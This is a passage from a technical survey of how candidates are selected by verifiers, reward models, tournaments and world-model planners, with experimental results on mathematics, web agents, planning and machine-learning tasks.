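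Step labels from people are expensive, so *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* combines step labels with outcome labels. Its scorer had the best average accuracy across six generators, slightly ahead of a Qwen scorer trained on many more step labels.

### Verifiers that reason before the verdict

The scorers described so far read a solution once and output numbers. A *generative verifier* first writes an analysis of the solution and then gives a verdict in words, which must then be turned into a score.

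One method scores each candidate by the probability that a language model assigns to a particular next token. In *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025), the verifier writes out its reasoning, and the candidate's score is the probability that the final token is "Yes". The system can then rank a candidate that scores 0.95 above one that scores 0.60, even though the verdict on both is "Yes".

*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) divides the probability of the verdict token by the total probability of the five most likely tokens. This measures confidence in whichever verdict the model gave, so a confident "Incorrect" scores as high as a confident "Correct". A selector that used the score without the verdict would sometimes pick the candidate with the most confident "Incorrect" verdict. Both systems also use tools such as a code interpreter, so their overall results don't show how well a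 purely learned verifier performs.

Written reasoning does not fix every weakness in a verifier. Kang and colleagues asked small models to check sums of three-digit numbers. A 1-billion-parameter model got much worse as the sums grew longer, while a 3-billion-parameter model held steady.

The verifier's verdict can vary with its reasoning, so a system can also call the verifier several times and use the share of positive verdicts as the score. Three positive verdicts out of five give a score of 0.6. This works even when the model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities.

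Asking a judge the same question several times helps only a little, since a judge that misses an error once will often miss it again. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) asked a judge which of two solutions was better, either once or five times with a majority vote. Across two generators and four benchmarks with right answers, the extra calls raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. Giving each of the five calls its own criterion, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge, raised it far more. For solutions by GPT-5.2 to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), accuracy was 69.3% with five identical questions and 82.7% with five different ones.

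### From scores to a single answer

Suppose four candidates for a mathematics problem have these scores:

| Candidate | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.90 |
| B | 15 | 0.60 |
| C | 15 | 0.55 |
| D | 20 | 0.85 |

A judge also reads the solutions in pairs. It places D above all the others, A above B and C, and B above C. The common selection rules now give different results:

- *Highest score* returns A, with the answer 12.
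- *Score-weighted voting* adds up the scores behind each final answer. The answer 15 gets 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15, more than 12 or 20, so it wins.
- A *pairwise tournament* returns D, with the answer 20.
- *Random choice weighted by score*, often called soft best-of-N, can return any of them. A common version makes each candidate's chance proportional to e^(score/T), where the temperature T sets how much the scores matter. At T = 0.1, A has a 59% chance, D 36%, B 3% and C 2%. At T = 1, all four have between 21% and 29%.

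Score-weighted voting helps when correct solutions tend to reach the same final answer and wrong ones don't. It needs final answers that a program can match, so it can't choose among essays. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by letting only the top-scored solutions vote than by picking the single highest-scored one. With 100 solutions, letting the top three to five vote worked best. Lightman and colleagues, who had a better scorer, saw no noticeable gain from weighted voting.

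A judge that compares candidates in a tournament can notice differences it would miss when scoring them separately, such as two solutions counting the same arrangements in different ways. In an all-pairs tournament, a candidate gets one point for each win, and the one with the most points is chosen. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that such a tournament picks an acceptable answer, if there is one, whenever the judge is right about every pair that contains exactly one acceptable answer. If B of the candidates are unacceptable, each acceptable one beats all of them and gets at least B points. An unacceptable one can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it gets at most B − 1. The judge's errors between two acceptable answers, or between two unacceptable ones, don't affect this guarantee.

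Comparing every pair among 32 candidates takes 496 matches. A knockout takes only 31, but one bad judgement can eliminate the best candidate. Lee and colleagues model this by giving the best candidate the same chance of winning every match, which they call an idealization. If that chance is 90%, the best candidate survives all five rounds with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. In Guan and Du's experiments, changing the bracket made little difference because most pools had several correct candidates, so losing one left others in play.

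*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also uses a knockout, with a model trained to reason before it compares, and accuracy rose with each round. The evidence is mixed on whether comparing candidates is better than scoring them separately. Guan and Du found that comparisons beat yes-or-no approvals by the same judges on the same criteria in almost every test. For proofs, however, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that separate scores from a specialized grader beat both all-pairs and knockout selection. A count of five approvals gives a coarse score with many ties, while the proof grader gives finer scores with more context, so comparison may help most when the separate scores are coarse.

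Random choice gives up some expected score in return for depending less on the top-rated candidate, which may be overrated.

### When the generator changes

A scorer learns from the mistakes of the generator that produced its training data. If that generator's wrong solutions usually contain arithmetic errors, the scorer can do well by learning to spot those errors, which is the kind of coarse cue Cobbe and colleagues suspected scorers rely on. If a stronger generator gets its arithmetic right but misreads the question, the scorer gives its wrong solutions high scores because they contain none of the errors it learned to spot.

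Starting the verifier from a copy of the generator can help. Cobbe and colleagues got slightly better results this way than when they started it from the original language model.

However, similarity between the verifier and the generator can do harm when the verifier has not been trained on labelled solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models used as verifiers helped less as their own solutions became more like the generator's. Models often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning, so they gained little from checking their own work. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B score 12 of its own solutions to each problem. The result was worse than a majority vote on five of seven benchmarks and about the same on the other two.

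The form of the question also affects how well a model checks its own work. When Guan and Du had GPT-5-mini compare its own AIME solutions by separate criteria, its accuracy was 64.7%, against 57.3% with yes-or-no approvals and 53.3% with majority voting. Self-checking can therefore help, but a single score from the generator is a poor way to do it.

A larger verifier does not reliably catch more errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that the generator's ability affects how easily a verifier can detect its errors, and that larger verifiers brought no benefit on answers from strong generators.

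Verifiers can also select poorly in a subject they weren't trained on. Liu tested four verifiers trained for mathematics on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All four were less accurate than majority voting, scoring between 26.8% and 32.3% against 33.3%. Perfect selection from the same candidates would have scored 53.0%.

### What best-of-N comparisons do to the reward

Engineers often use best-of-N to build preference data. They draw N answers, have a person or a model pick the best, and pair it with either a random answer or the worst one from the same pool. Pukdee and colleagues study what a reward model learns from such pairs. They assume that the best answer is always identified correctly.

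Their clearest result is for a simplified case in which the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. Let F be the share of the generator's answers that are no better than a given answer. When individual answers are rare, that answer is about N × F^(N−1) times as likely to be the best of N as it is to appear in a single draw. The learned reward is the logarithm of this ratio plus a constant, or

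r ≈ (N − 1) × ln F + constant

The reward rises with F, so it ranks answers correctly, but the gaps between scores grow with N. If one answer is better than 90% of the generator's output and another is better than half of it, the gap between their rewards is 0.59 when N is 2 and 4.1 when N is 8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this raises the predicted probability that the first answer wins from 64% to 98%, although neither answer has changed.

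F depends only on rank, so in this case the reward does not measure how much better one answer is than another. Two answers of nearly equal quality can have very different scores if the generator produces many answers whose quality falls between theirs. There is no such exact formula for pairs drawn from the same pool, but as N grows, the learned reward approaches this formula, or the equivalent for best against worst.

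Larger pools also leave gaps in the data. The preferred answer is nearly always close to the top of the generator's range, so few pairs contain two answers of middling quality. If each pair consists of the best and worst of N = 8 answers, the rejected answer comes from the better half of that range in only one pool out of 256, on average. Yet a selector often has to choose between two good answers, and would do so more often with a better generator.

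Pukdee and colleagues recommend large pools when preference labels are scarce, because a larger pool makes each comparison more informative, and smaller pools when labels are plentiful and generating answers is the main constraint. They also suggest adjusting the generator so that more of its answers fall between the ones the reward model must tell apart.

### Gains in mathematics

Majority voting often gets much of the available gain without a scorer. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a typical example. On AIME 2024, a single attempt by Qwen-3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 24 of 30 problems, and a majority vote over 16 attempts solved 26. Selection with RRM-7B, a trained reasoning scorer that compares answers in pairs, solved 25. On AIME 2025, the single attempt solved 22, and majority voting and RRM-7B selection each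 solved 24.

*TrajSelector* (2025) uses a small scorer that takes the generator's internal representations as input. With 32 candidates, it beat majority voting by 4.6 points on average and other process reward models by 4.3 to 12.2 points. Those other models therefore ranged from 0.3 points above majority voting to 7.6 points below it.

Liu tested the four trained verifiers on 12 candidates per problem from Qwen3-235B. On 500 MATH problems, voting solved 476 and perfect selection would have solved 493. The best verifier, AceMath-72B, solved 478, and the other three solved between 464 and 473. On AIME 2024, AceMath-72B solved 17 of 30 problems, which were all the problems with a correct candidate, while voting solved 11. On AIME 2025, it solved one more problem than voting. A vote among four different models, each attempting the problem once, matched or beat every trained verifier on all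 three tests.

For stronger generators, the experiments by Guan and Du are the most informative. They drew eight candidates per problem and compared majority voting, their knockout tournament, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that led the benchmark RewardBench 2 at the time. The tests were AIME, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. In numbers of problems solved, the results were:

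| Generator and test | Majority vote | Reward model | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, AIME (150) | 145 | 146 | 147 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, HMMT (93) | 47 | 47 | 51 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (300) | 144 | 130 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME (150) | 99 | 102 | 124 |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT (93) | 25 | 28 | 37 |
| GPT-5.2, Humanity's Last Exam (300) | 36 | 35 | 45 |

The trained reward model never solved more than three problems more than voting, and with Gemini on Humanity's Last Exam it solved 14 fewer. The larger gains came from the tournament, whose judges were prompted language models with no special training. These judges were smaller than the generators, so a verifier can be useful without being the stronger model. But with Gemini, the tournament led by two problems on one mathematics test and four on the other. It also uses up to about four times as many input tokens as yes-or-no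 approvals by the same judges.

Han and colleagues' results show that a strong generator can gain little from repeated sampling when the verifier is weak. Their system stops at the first answer the verifier accepts. When o3-mini solved MATH problems, a single attempt scored 87.9% and majority voting scored 91.1%. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the system scored 88.3%. It drew only 1.3 answers per problem on average, so GPT-4o must have accepted most first attempts. With o1-mini as the verifier, the system scored 91.4%, slightly above majority voting, with far fewer samples. Both verifiers could use tools.

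### General chat

Results in mathematics are a poor guide to general chat. Two good replies to a request for advice rarely share a final answer, so majority voting can't be used. The natural baseline is then a single reply, which a scorer could easily beat without being very good. However, a reward model trained on readers' preferences is at least trained to predict the right thing.

Guan and Du did not test summarization or long-form writing. Their closest task is chess, where the generator proposes a move and a chess engine rates the resulting position in pawns, so answers are graded rather than marked right or wrong. With GPT-5.2, voting averaged 1.87 pawns, the reward model 1.67 and the tournament 1.98. With Gemini-3.1-Pro, the figures were 0.03, 0.11 and 0.17. The tournament kept its advantage on this task, but a chess engine applies one fixed standard, whereas readers of a chat reply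 often disagree.

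## How does a world model choose among plans?

A planner with a world model predicts where each plan leads and rates the result. Game-playing programs have done this since the 1950s. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had. It learned the weights from play by adjusting them to bring the current position's score closer to the score it found by looking further ahead. The program didn't have to learn a world model, because the rules of checkers determine what every move does.

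Most problems don't come with such rules, so Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, also learned the model. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns to predict only the rewards, values and promising moves it uses for planning, without reconstructing the full board or screen.

### The planning loop

The basic procedure takes a learned model, a value function and the current state, and repeats these steps:

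1. Sample N sequences of H actions each.
2. For each sequence, use the model to predict the state after the first action, then the state after the second, and so on to the end.
3. Add up the predicted rewards along the way and the value function's estimate for the final state.
4. Execute the first action of the sequence with the highest total.
5. Observe the state that really follows, and start again from there.

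Engineers call this loop *model predictive control*. It is best-of-N with plans as the candidates, repeated at every step. The proxy score of a plan is

score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H + V(s_H)

where each r is a predicted reward, s_H is the predicted final state and V is the value function. The last term stands for everything that happens after the plan ends. Suppose one plan earns a reward of 1 at once and ends in a state worth 2, while another earns nothing and ends in a state worth 5. The second plan wins by 5 to 3, but a planner that ignored V would choose the first.

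In many robot tasks, the goal is a picture of how things should look. The planner minimizes the distance between the predicted final state and this goal. Current systems usually measure that distance with a *latent world model*, which predicts a compressed description of the next camera image instead of its pixels. One example is V-JEPA 2, which learns from video. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as evidence that such models can support planning. Another example, DINO-WM, predicts the features that an existing image encoder would produce.

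Random sampling rarely finds a good plan when the plan is long. The *cross-entropy method* uses the scores from one round of samples to direct the next. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied the version that comes with DINO-WM and a similar model called LeWM. Its plans have 25 actions, in five blocks of five, and it works as follows:

1. Give every action in the plan a mean and a spread, with a wide spread at first.
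2. Sample 300 plans and predict the cost of each.
3. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Set the means and spreads to match those 30 plans.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 30 rounds, and return the final means as the plan.

The planner thus evaluates 9,000 samples to choose one plan. A related method, MPPI, averages all the samples in each round, giving more weight to those with a lower predicted cost.

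### A wall the model has not learned

Suppose a point moves one metre per step and has ten steps to get as close as it can to a goal 10 metres to the east. Halfway there, a wall crosses the direct line and extends 3 metres to the north and 4 metres to the south. The model learned from recordings in which the point never touched the wall, so it predicts motion correctly everywhere except there. The planner samples five paths:

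| Path | Predicted distance from goal | True distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight east | 0 m | 5.0 m |
| Round the north end of the wall | 1.7 m | 1.7 m |
| Round the south end of the wall | 2.8 m | 2.8 m |
| Due north | 14.1 m | 14.1 m |
| Due west | 20.0 m | 20.0 m |

Four of the five predictions are exact, and the model ranks those four paths correctly. But the planner picks the fifth path, the straight one, which stops at the wall. That path looks best only because the model leaves out the wall.

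In *model exploitation*, the search settles on plans that the model overrates. Choosing the highest-scoring plan is enough to cause this, because a plan can score high by being good or by being overrated. The planner doesn't need any representation of the model's weaknesses.

Sampling more paths can make the problem worse. Suppose one random path in fifty goes through the wall and seems to end nearer the goal than any path around it. Ten samples have an 18% chance of including such a path, and 300 samples have a 99.8% chance. The cross-entropy method then centres its next samples on the paths through the wall.

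### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian and colleagues measured the same effect in released models by executing the planner's current plan after every round of search. In their Wall task, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM, the plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

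The cause was a fault in the training data. The recorded images showed the agent moving twice as far per action as the recorded positions did. The model learned both rates and predicted that an action would change the agent's position by only half the true distance, so the planner chose actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82%. The faulty model's error on its validation data had been normal, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem.

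Exploitation can happen without unusual actions. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the planned actions lay outside the range of the training data, yet the final plan failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The effect varied widely across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8%.

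One measurement from the Wall task shows that selection depends more on prediction error as the rounds continue. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs after ten rounds, but only 44% did after 20.

### Comparing plans and optimizing them

A world model that is useful for comparing one set of plans can be useless for another. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CriticJEPA* with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. In their three-level world model, H-JEPA, the upper levels choose subgoals and the lowest chooses movements. Its usual planner starts with random actions and adjusts them by gradient descent, repeatedly changing each one slightly to lower the predicted cost.

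At 720 points in the maze, they compared the predicted result of this search with the real one. The true error, which measures how far the robot ended up from its current subgoal, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten adjustments and was 23.4 after 90. Over the whole search, the amount by which the model underestimated the error grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

Liu and colleagues then reset the simulator to each of 300 saved states and executed eight plans from each of three sources. This let them check the model's ranking against the real one:

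| Source of the eight plans | Model picked the best one | True error of its pick |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| A generator trained to propose plans for the goal | 22.0% | 23.0 |

The model was no better at finding the best of eight optimized plans than a random pick, which would succeed 12.5% of the time. It ranked the recorded actions most accurately, but its picks from them gave the worst results because those actions came from similar positions without regard to the current goal. Its picks from the generator's plans gave the best results, even though it ranked those plans less accurately than the recorded actions.

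Liu and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the model's error. If the model underestimates every plan's cost by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so only differences in error between plans can mislead a comparison. Gradient search, however, lowers the predicted cost, which is the true cost minus the underestimate, so each adjustment partly lowers the true cost and partly increases the underestimate. A second explanation is that long optimization leaves eight plans of similar quality, which would be hard for any model to rank. The gradient search results at the 720 points favour the first explanation, since the underestimate grew there while the true error stopped falling.

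Choosing among 100 of the generator's plans without optimization gave a true error of 20.2 at the same 720 points. Gradient search had a higher true error at every number of adjustments tested.

### How errors build up over a plan

A plan of H steps needs H predictions in a row, each starting from the one before. To find out how much this can distort the score, suppose first that only the final state earns a reward, between 0 and 1. Let ε be the model's largest one-step error, measured as *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event at the next step. The bound follows in four steps:

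1. Imagine the model and the world running side by side from the same state, with their random outcomes matched as often as their probabilities allow. As long as they have agreed so far, they separate at the next step with probability at most ε.
2. The chance that they have separated by step H is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H. This is never more than Hε, and never more than 1.
3. If they have not separated, they end in the same state and earn the same reward. If they have, the two rewards differ by at most 1. The expected rewards therefore differ by at most the smaller of 1 and Hε.
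4. The planner scores the final state with a learned evaluator, which may be wrong by up to δ. This adds at most δ.

Together, these give

|predicted value − true value| ≤ min(1, Hε) + δ

With a one-step error of 1%, the first term is at most 0.10 for a ten-step plan and 0.50 for a 50-step plan. It reaches 1 at 100 steps, and the bound guarantees nothing for plans of that length or longer. Lee and colleagues also separate simulation error from evaluator error, for agents that predict the result of running a program.

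The bound is different when the agent can earn a reward at every step, because an early mistake then affects all the later rewards. If the rewards are known exactly and lie between 0 and 1, the bound in *Dual-Frontier* (2026) comes to ε × H(H − 1)/2. With an error ε of 1%, the bound is 0.45 for a plan of H = 10 steps and 49.5 for one of 100 steps, so it grows roughly with the square of the plan's length. But the most the agent can earn also grows, from 10 to 100. As a share of that maximum, the bound rises from 4.5% to 49.5%, roughly in proportion to length.

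*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites this quadratic growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. Others think the usual theory overstates the danger of long simulations. Lobel's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the standard bounds are loose, and are uninformative when rewards far in the future count almost as much as immediate ones. Its tighter bound grows less than proportionally with the model's error. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that growth in proportion to length is generally the best achievable, with or without a model. It suggests that when errors build up badly in practice, the likely cause is the one-step error, because engineers don't train or measure it as the theory requires.

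The wall example supports that suggestion. The bound uses the largest error over all states and actions, and at the wall the model assigns probability 1 to something that never happens, so ε is 1. The bound is then useless even for a one-step plan, although nearly every prediction is exact. The average error on recorded data would be close to zero, but it is a poor guide to the model's error on the plans a planner will choose. As *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out, recordings often come from experts, while the planner can try any action that improves the score.

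A second gap appears after the model's first mistake, because the model must then predict from a state that may be impossible. Models that predict pixels, for example, can generate arrangements that the real system never produces. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) therefore discusses a different measure, the accuracy of predictions that start from states the model generated. For deterministic systems and plans fixed in advance, this measure gives a tighter bound than the usual one-step error.

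Even when a bound on each plan's error is valid, a planner choosing between two plans can lose more than that bound, because the model may underrate the better plan and overrate the worse one. *Dual-Frontier* gives an example in which two actions are worth 0.2 and 0, and the model values both at 0.1. Each estimate is off by only 0.1, but the planner loses 0.2 if it breaks the tie by picking the worse action.

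### What replanning repairs

Each time the planner replans, it starts from the real state instead of a predicted one. If wind pushes the point half a metre off course, the next plan begins from the point's actual position, so the earlier error doesn't carry over. The later part of each plan matters less because the planner discards it without acting on it, but it still has to be good enough to identify the right first action.

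On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues found that the planner's first plan solved 54% of problems, and that making a second plan from where the first ended raised this to 88%. These searches stopped after ten rounds, before exploitation had done much damage. On the cube task, a second plan raised success only from 64% to 70%.

Replanning doesn't correct the model. In the wall example, the point moves east for five steps and stops. The planner observes that the point is still 5 metres from the goal, predicts that five more steps east will get it there, and sends it into the wall again. To get past the wall, the system needs to learn from the collision, or at least record it. Replanning also doesn't help if the first action does irreversible damage, or if the value function overrates a dead end.

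The effects of luck in the search can also persist despite replanning. Liu and colleagues ran the original H-JEPA planner, which replans throughout, three times on the same 50 mazes. The runs solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the mazes, but 92% were solved in at least one run. The model was the same each time, so the differences came from the random starting points of the searches.

### Language models that predict web pages

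An agent that works on websites can use a language model as its world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* traces this line of work to WMA and WebDreamer, the agent that predicts pages in words. A later model, WebWorld, was the first trained at scale on the open web.

In *DynaWeb* (2026), the world model's input includes the web page's address, the proposed action and the page's *accessibility tree*, a text outline of its buttons, links and other contents. The model must first reason about what would change, then write out the complete outline of the next page, even if nothing changes.

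Most of that output doesn't help in choosing an action. If one click opens a menu and another adds an item to a basket, the two resulting outlines may share hundreds of lines and differ in only a few. A short summary may leave out the important difference. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) proposes training the model on these differences. It uses 7,730 points at which recorded visits reached the same page but continued with different actions. The world model describes the result of one action. A separate judge sees only that description and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed an alternative. The world model is rewarded if the judge picks the page that followed the action.

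On held-out pages, the judge picked correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for descriptions by WebDreamer's model and 70.2% for descriptions by WebWorld's. When the researchers trained the same base model on the same data to write full outlines, accuracy was 47.8%, slightly below chance. These results fit the idea behind MuZero that a planner's model should learn only what the planner needs.

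The researchers then used GPT-4o as a web agent on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites. Choosing one action at a time, it completed 13.9% of tasks. When it proposed five actions at each step and ranked them without predictions, it completed 21.8%. When it also read a predicted result for each action, it completed 28.5%. Prediction helped, but slightly more than half of the total gain came from considering several actions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger agent, which may foresee more by itself, would gain as much.

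### When agents make poor use of foresight

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that, unlike the one in that experiment, could choose when to simulate. Nine models that handle both text and images had a simulator as an optional tool for four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the task environment, so its predictions were always right.

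Average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models, rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and did not change for one. GPT-5 used the simulator at least once in 21% of cases. Llama-4-Maverick used it in more than 99%, yet its success fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, performance dropped further.

Since the simulator made no errors, the failures must have come from how the agents used it. Many agents got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans without acting. Agents succeeded less often on tasks where they called the simulator more, though this may partly be because they call it more on harder tasks. In a second set of tests, the agents answered questions about images and could ask a video model, Wan2.1, to show what a described change would look like. Access to the video model made almost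 no difference to accuracy, and GPT-5 never used it.

Qian and colleagues observed that agents tended to simulate one guess to confirm it. They recommend simulating several possibilities and choosing among them, as the web agent above did. This contrast suggests that a fixed procedure for sampling and comparing may help a weak agent more than the freedom to simulate at will, but the two studies used different tasks, and no one has yet compared the two approaches directly.

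*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested whether simulating a plan first helps agents that use software tools. The agents had to combine services from two or three providers, such as one that lists networks and another that reports on them. The baseline agent called a tool, read the response and then decided what to do next. Six other versions used simulated responses to write a whole plan before executing it. Simulation improved the choice of tools, which an AI judge scored at 41.0% to 60.3%, against 36.4% for the baseline. But all six versions fulfilled the task less well, scoring 31.4% to 38.5% against 46.8%. They all used more tokens too, up to 302,000 per task against the baseline's 49,000.

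Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that fulfilment scores don't capture the purpose of simulation, and they propose an additional measure that rewards agents for making fewer and more successful tool calls. The simulating agents do much better on that measure, but fulfilment matters more to a user who wants the task done. The simulating agents also could not revise a plan once execution had begun, so their lower fulfilment may result from losing real feedback rather than from bad predictions.

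### Does learning to predict improve action?

Some developers train the agent itself to predict what it will observe next, in the hope that it will then act better. Success does often rise after such training. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, checked whether the predictions were responsible. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in three ways. One version earned a reward for predicting the true next observation, another for predicting an observation taken from a different moment, and the third received rewards by coin flip. The table gives results from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, when the agent could see a list of allowed actions:

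| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The agent trained on mismatched observations predicted much worse than the untrained one, but it still achieved 89% of the gain in single-attempt success. Training on coin flips achieved 73% of the gain. Without the list of actions, training on true observations led to the lowest single-attempt success rate of the three, at 9.0%, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for coin flips.

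The training seems to have changed behavior that has little to do with foresight. In the first setting, the agent failed to carry out any action in 14% to 20% of steps after training, down from 63%. The trained agents also compared alternatives more often and repeated themselves less. But correct predictions did help slightly in single attempts when the list was available.

These results are a reason to read reports of success after world-model training cautiously. They are weaker evidence about planning, because the agents in this test never sampled several actions and compared the predicted results. A world model could be useful for that comparison even if learning it did not improve the agent's first choice.

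### A model written as a program

A coding agent can also write its world model as a program. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules by playing. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people, so trying out a plan in the game can lower the score. Running the program uses no game actions, so the agent can test a sequence of actions in it first.

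The program can be wrong, so one version of the agent had tools for *replay verification*. They feed every recorded action into the program and check that the predicted screen matches the recorded one in every cell of the 64-by-64 grid. A mismatch shows where the agent's theory fails, but passing the check shows only that the program agrees with what has already happened. A program for the wall example would pass until the point first hit the wall.

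Rodionov compared this version with one that only had to keep written notes about the rules, though it could still write short scripts. The agents ran on four combinations of OpenAI model and reasoning effort, and later on two more with a newer model and updated software:

| Model and effort | Notes only | Program with replay | Token cost compared with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 39.2 | 1.8 times |
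| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 53.7 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 65.6 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 74.8 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | 99.0 | 2.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | 98.8 | 3.4 times |

The program with replay scored highest every time, sometimes by a small margin. A third version, which had to maintain a program but had no verification tools, scored lower than the version with notes in three of the first four settings, so writing a program was not enough by itself. The version with replay also received a fixed template for its program and repeated prompts to simplify it, so replay may not explain all of its advantage.

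Each agent played each game once, so the smaller differences are unreliable. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name from the agents, but a model that had seen a game in training might still recognize it from the screen and would then have fewer rules to discover.

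## Is it better to predict the outcome or to judge the candidate directly?

A direct selector scores the candidate itself, whereas a planner with a world model first predicts what the candidate would lead to. Machine-learning experiments are a good test case for comparing the two approaches because a run can take hours, the selector can read the whole program beforehand, and there are large records of programs that agents have written, along with their results.

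### Picking the better of two programs

Zheng and colleagues built their test from 895 programs that two agents, AIDE and AutoMind, had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks. The tasks include grading photographs of the retina and predicting taxi fares. Every program had run to the end and had a known test score. They paired programs written for the same task and dropped unclear cases, which left 18,438 pairs. For each pair, a language model read the task, both programs and a written report on the dataset, and had to name the program with the better score.

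DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode was right for 61.5% of the pairs and GPT-5.1 for 58.8%. Always picking the more complex program was right for 50.8%, hardly better than chance, so favoring complex code can't explain the models' results. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right for 76.4% of pairs on a task about matching phrases from patents, 49.2% on predicting volcanic eruptions and 38.7% on classifying forest cover.

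Zheng and colleagues also varied what DeepSeek-V3.2 could read:

| Input besides the task description | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Programs only | 56.7% |
| Programs and a description of unrelated data | 56.8% |
| Programs and raw statistics on the dataset | 59.0% |
| Programs and the written report | 61.3% |

Extra text alone made no difference, so the model must have used the report's content. Reasoning mattered about as much as the report. On a smaller set of 2,292 pairs, all with the report, the model was right on 61.3% of pairs when it reasoned before answering and 55.9% when it did not. Model size mattered less, since accuracy in the Qwen family barely rose between 30 billion and a trillion parameters.

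DeepSeek-V3.2 found the best program 43.4% of the time in lists of three, 35.0% in lists of four and 31.1% in lists of five. A random pick would be right 33%, 25% and 20% of the time, so the model's lead over chance stayed at 10 or 11 percentage points. The correlation between its rankings and the true ones also stayed between 0.22 and 0.25. The model's judgement therefore did not become noticeably worse on longer lists, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that it can't rank many programs consistently.

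Even this modest accuracy was useful inside an agent. AIDE keeps a tree of programs, improves the best one so far and runs each new version. Zheng and colleagues built ForeAgent on AIDE, but it runs only the program that DeepSeek-V3.2 picks from each batch of ten. They tested both agents on five scientific tasks, with three 12-hour runs each. ForeAgent explored 3.2 times as many programs as AIDE and converged in about a sixth of the time. When ForeAgent ran a program meant to improve on an earlier one, the hidden test score rose 53% of the time, compared with 30% for AIDE.

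The final results improved less. ForeAgent's *beat ratio*, the share of human competitors it outperformed, was on average 6% higher than the other agent's. Both agents beat every human competitor on a task about vaccine stability. On telling icebergs from ships, ForeAgent's ratio was 0.531 and the other agent's was 0.475, but repeated runs of either agent varied by more than this difference. On predicting pressure in a ventilator, ForeAgent's ratio was lower, at 0.295 compared with 0.308.

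### Why a prediction adds no evidence

DeepSeek-V3.2 reasons about how each program would train before it picks one, so Lee and colleagues count it as a kind of world model. They argue that an agent doesn't need this reasoning. They propose a *World Reward Model*, which takes the task and the candidates as input and returns each candidate's chance of winning or its expected score, without describing how the run would go.

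Their main theorem is that no selector that predicts first can beat the best direct selector with the same inputs. The proof is short:

1. Take one task and its candidates. Given everything in their text, candidate k has some probability p_k of scoring highest if all of them run.
2. A selector that imagines the runs first picks candidate k with some probability s_k. The pick can vary because the imagined run can vary.
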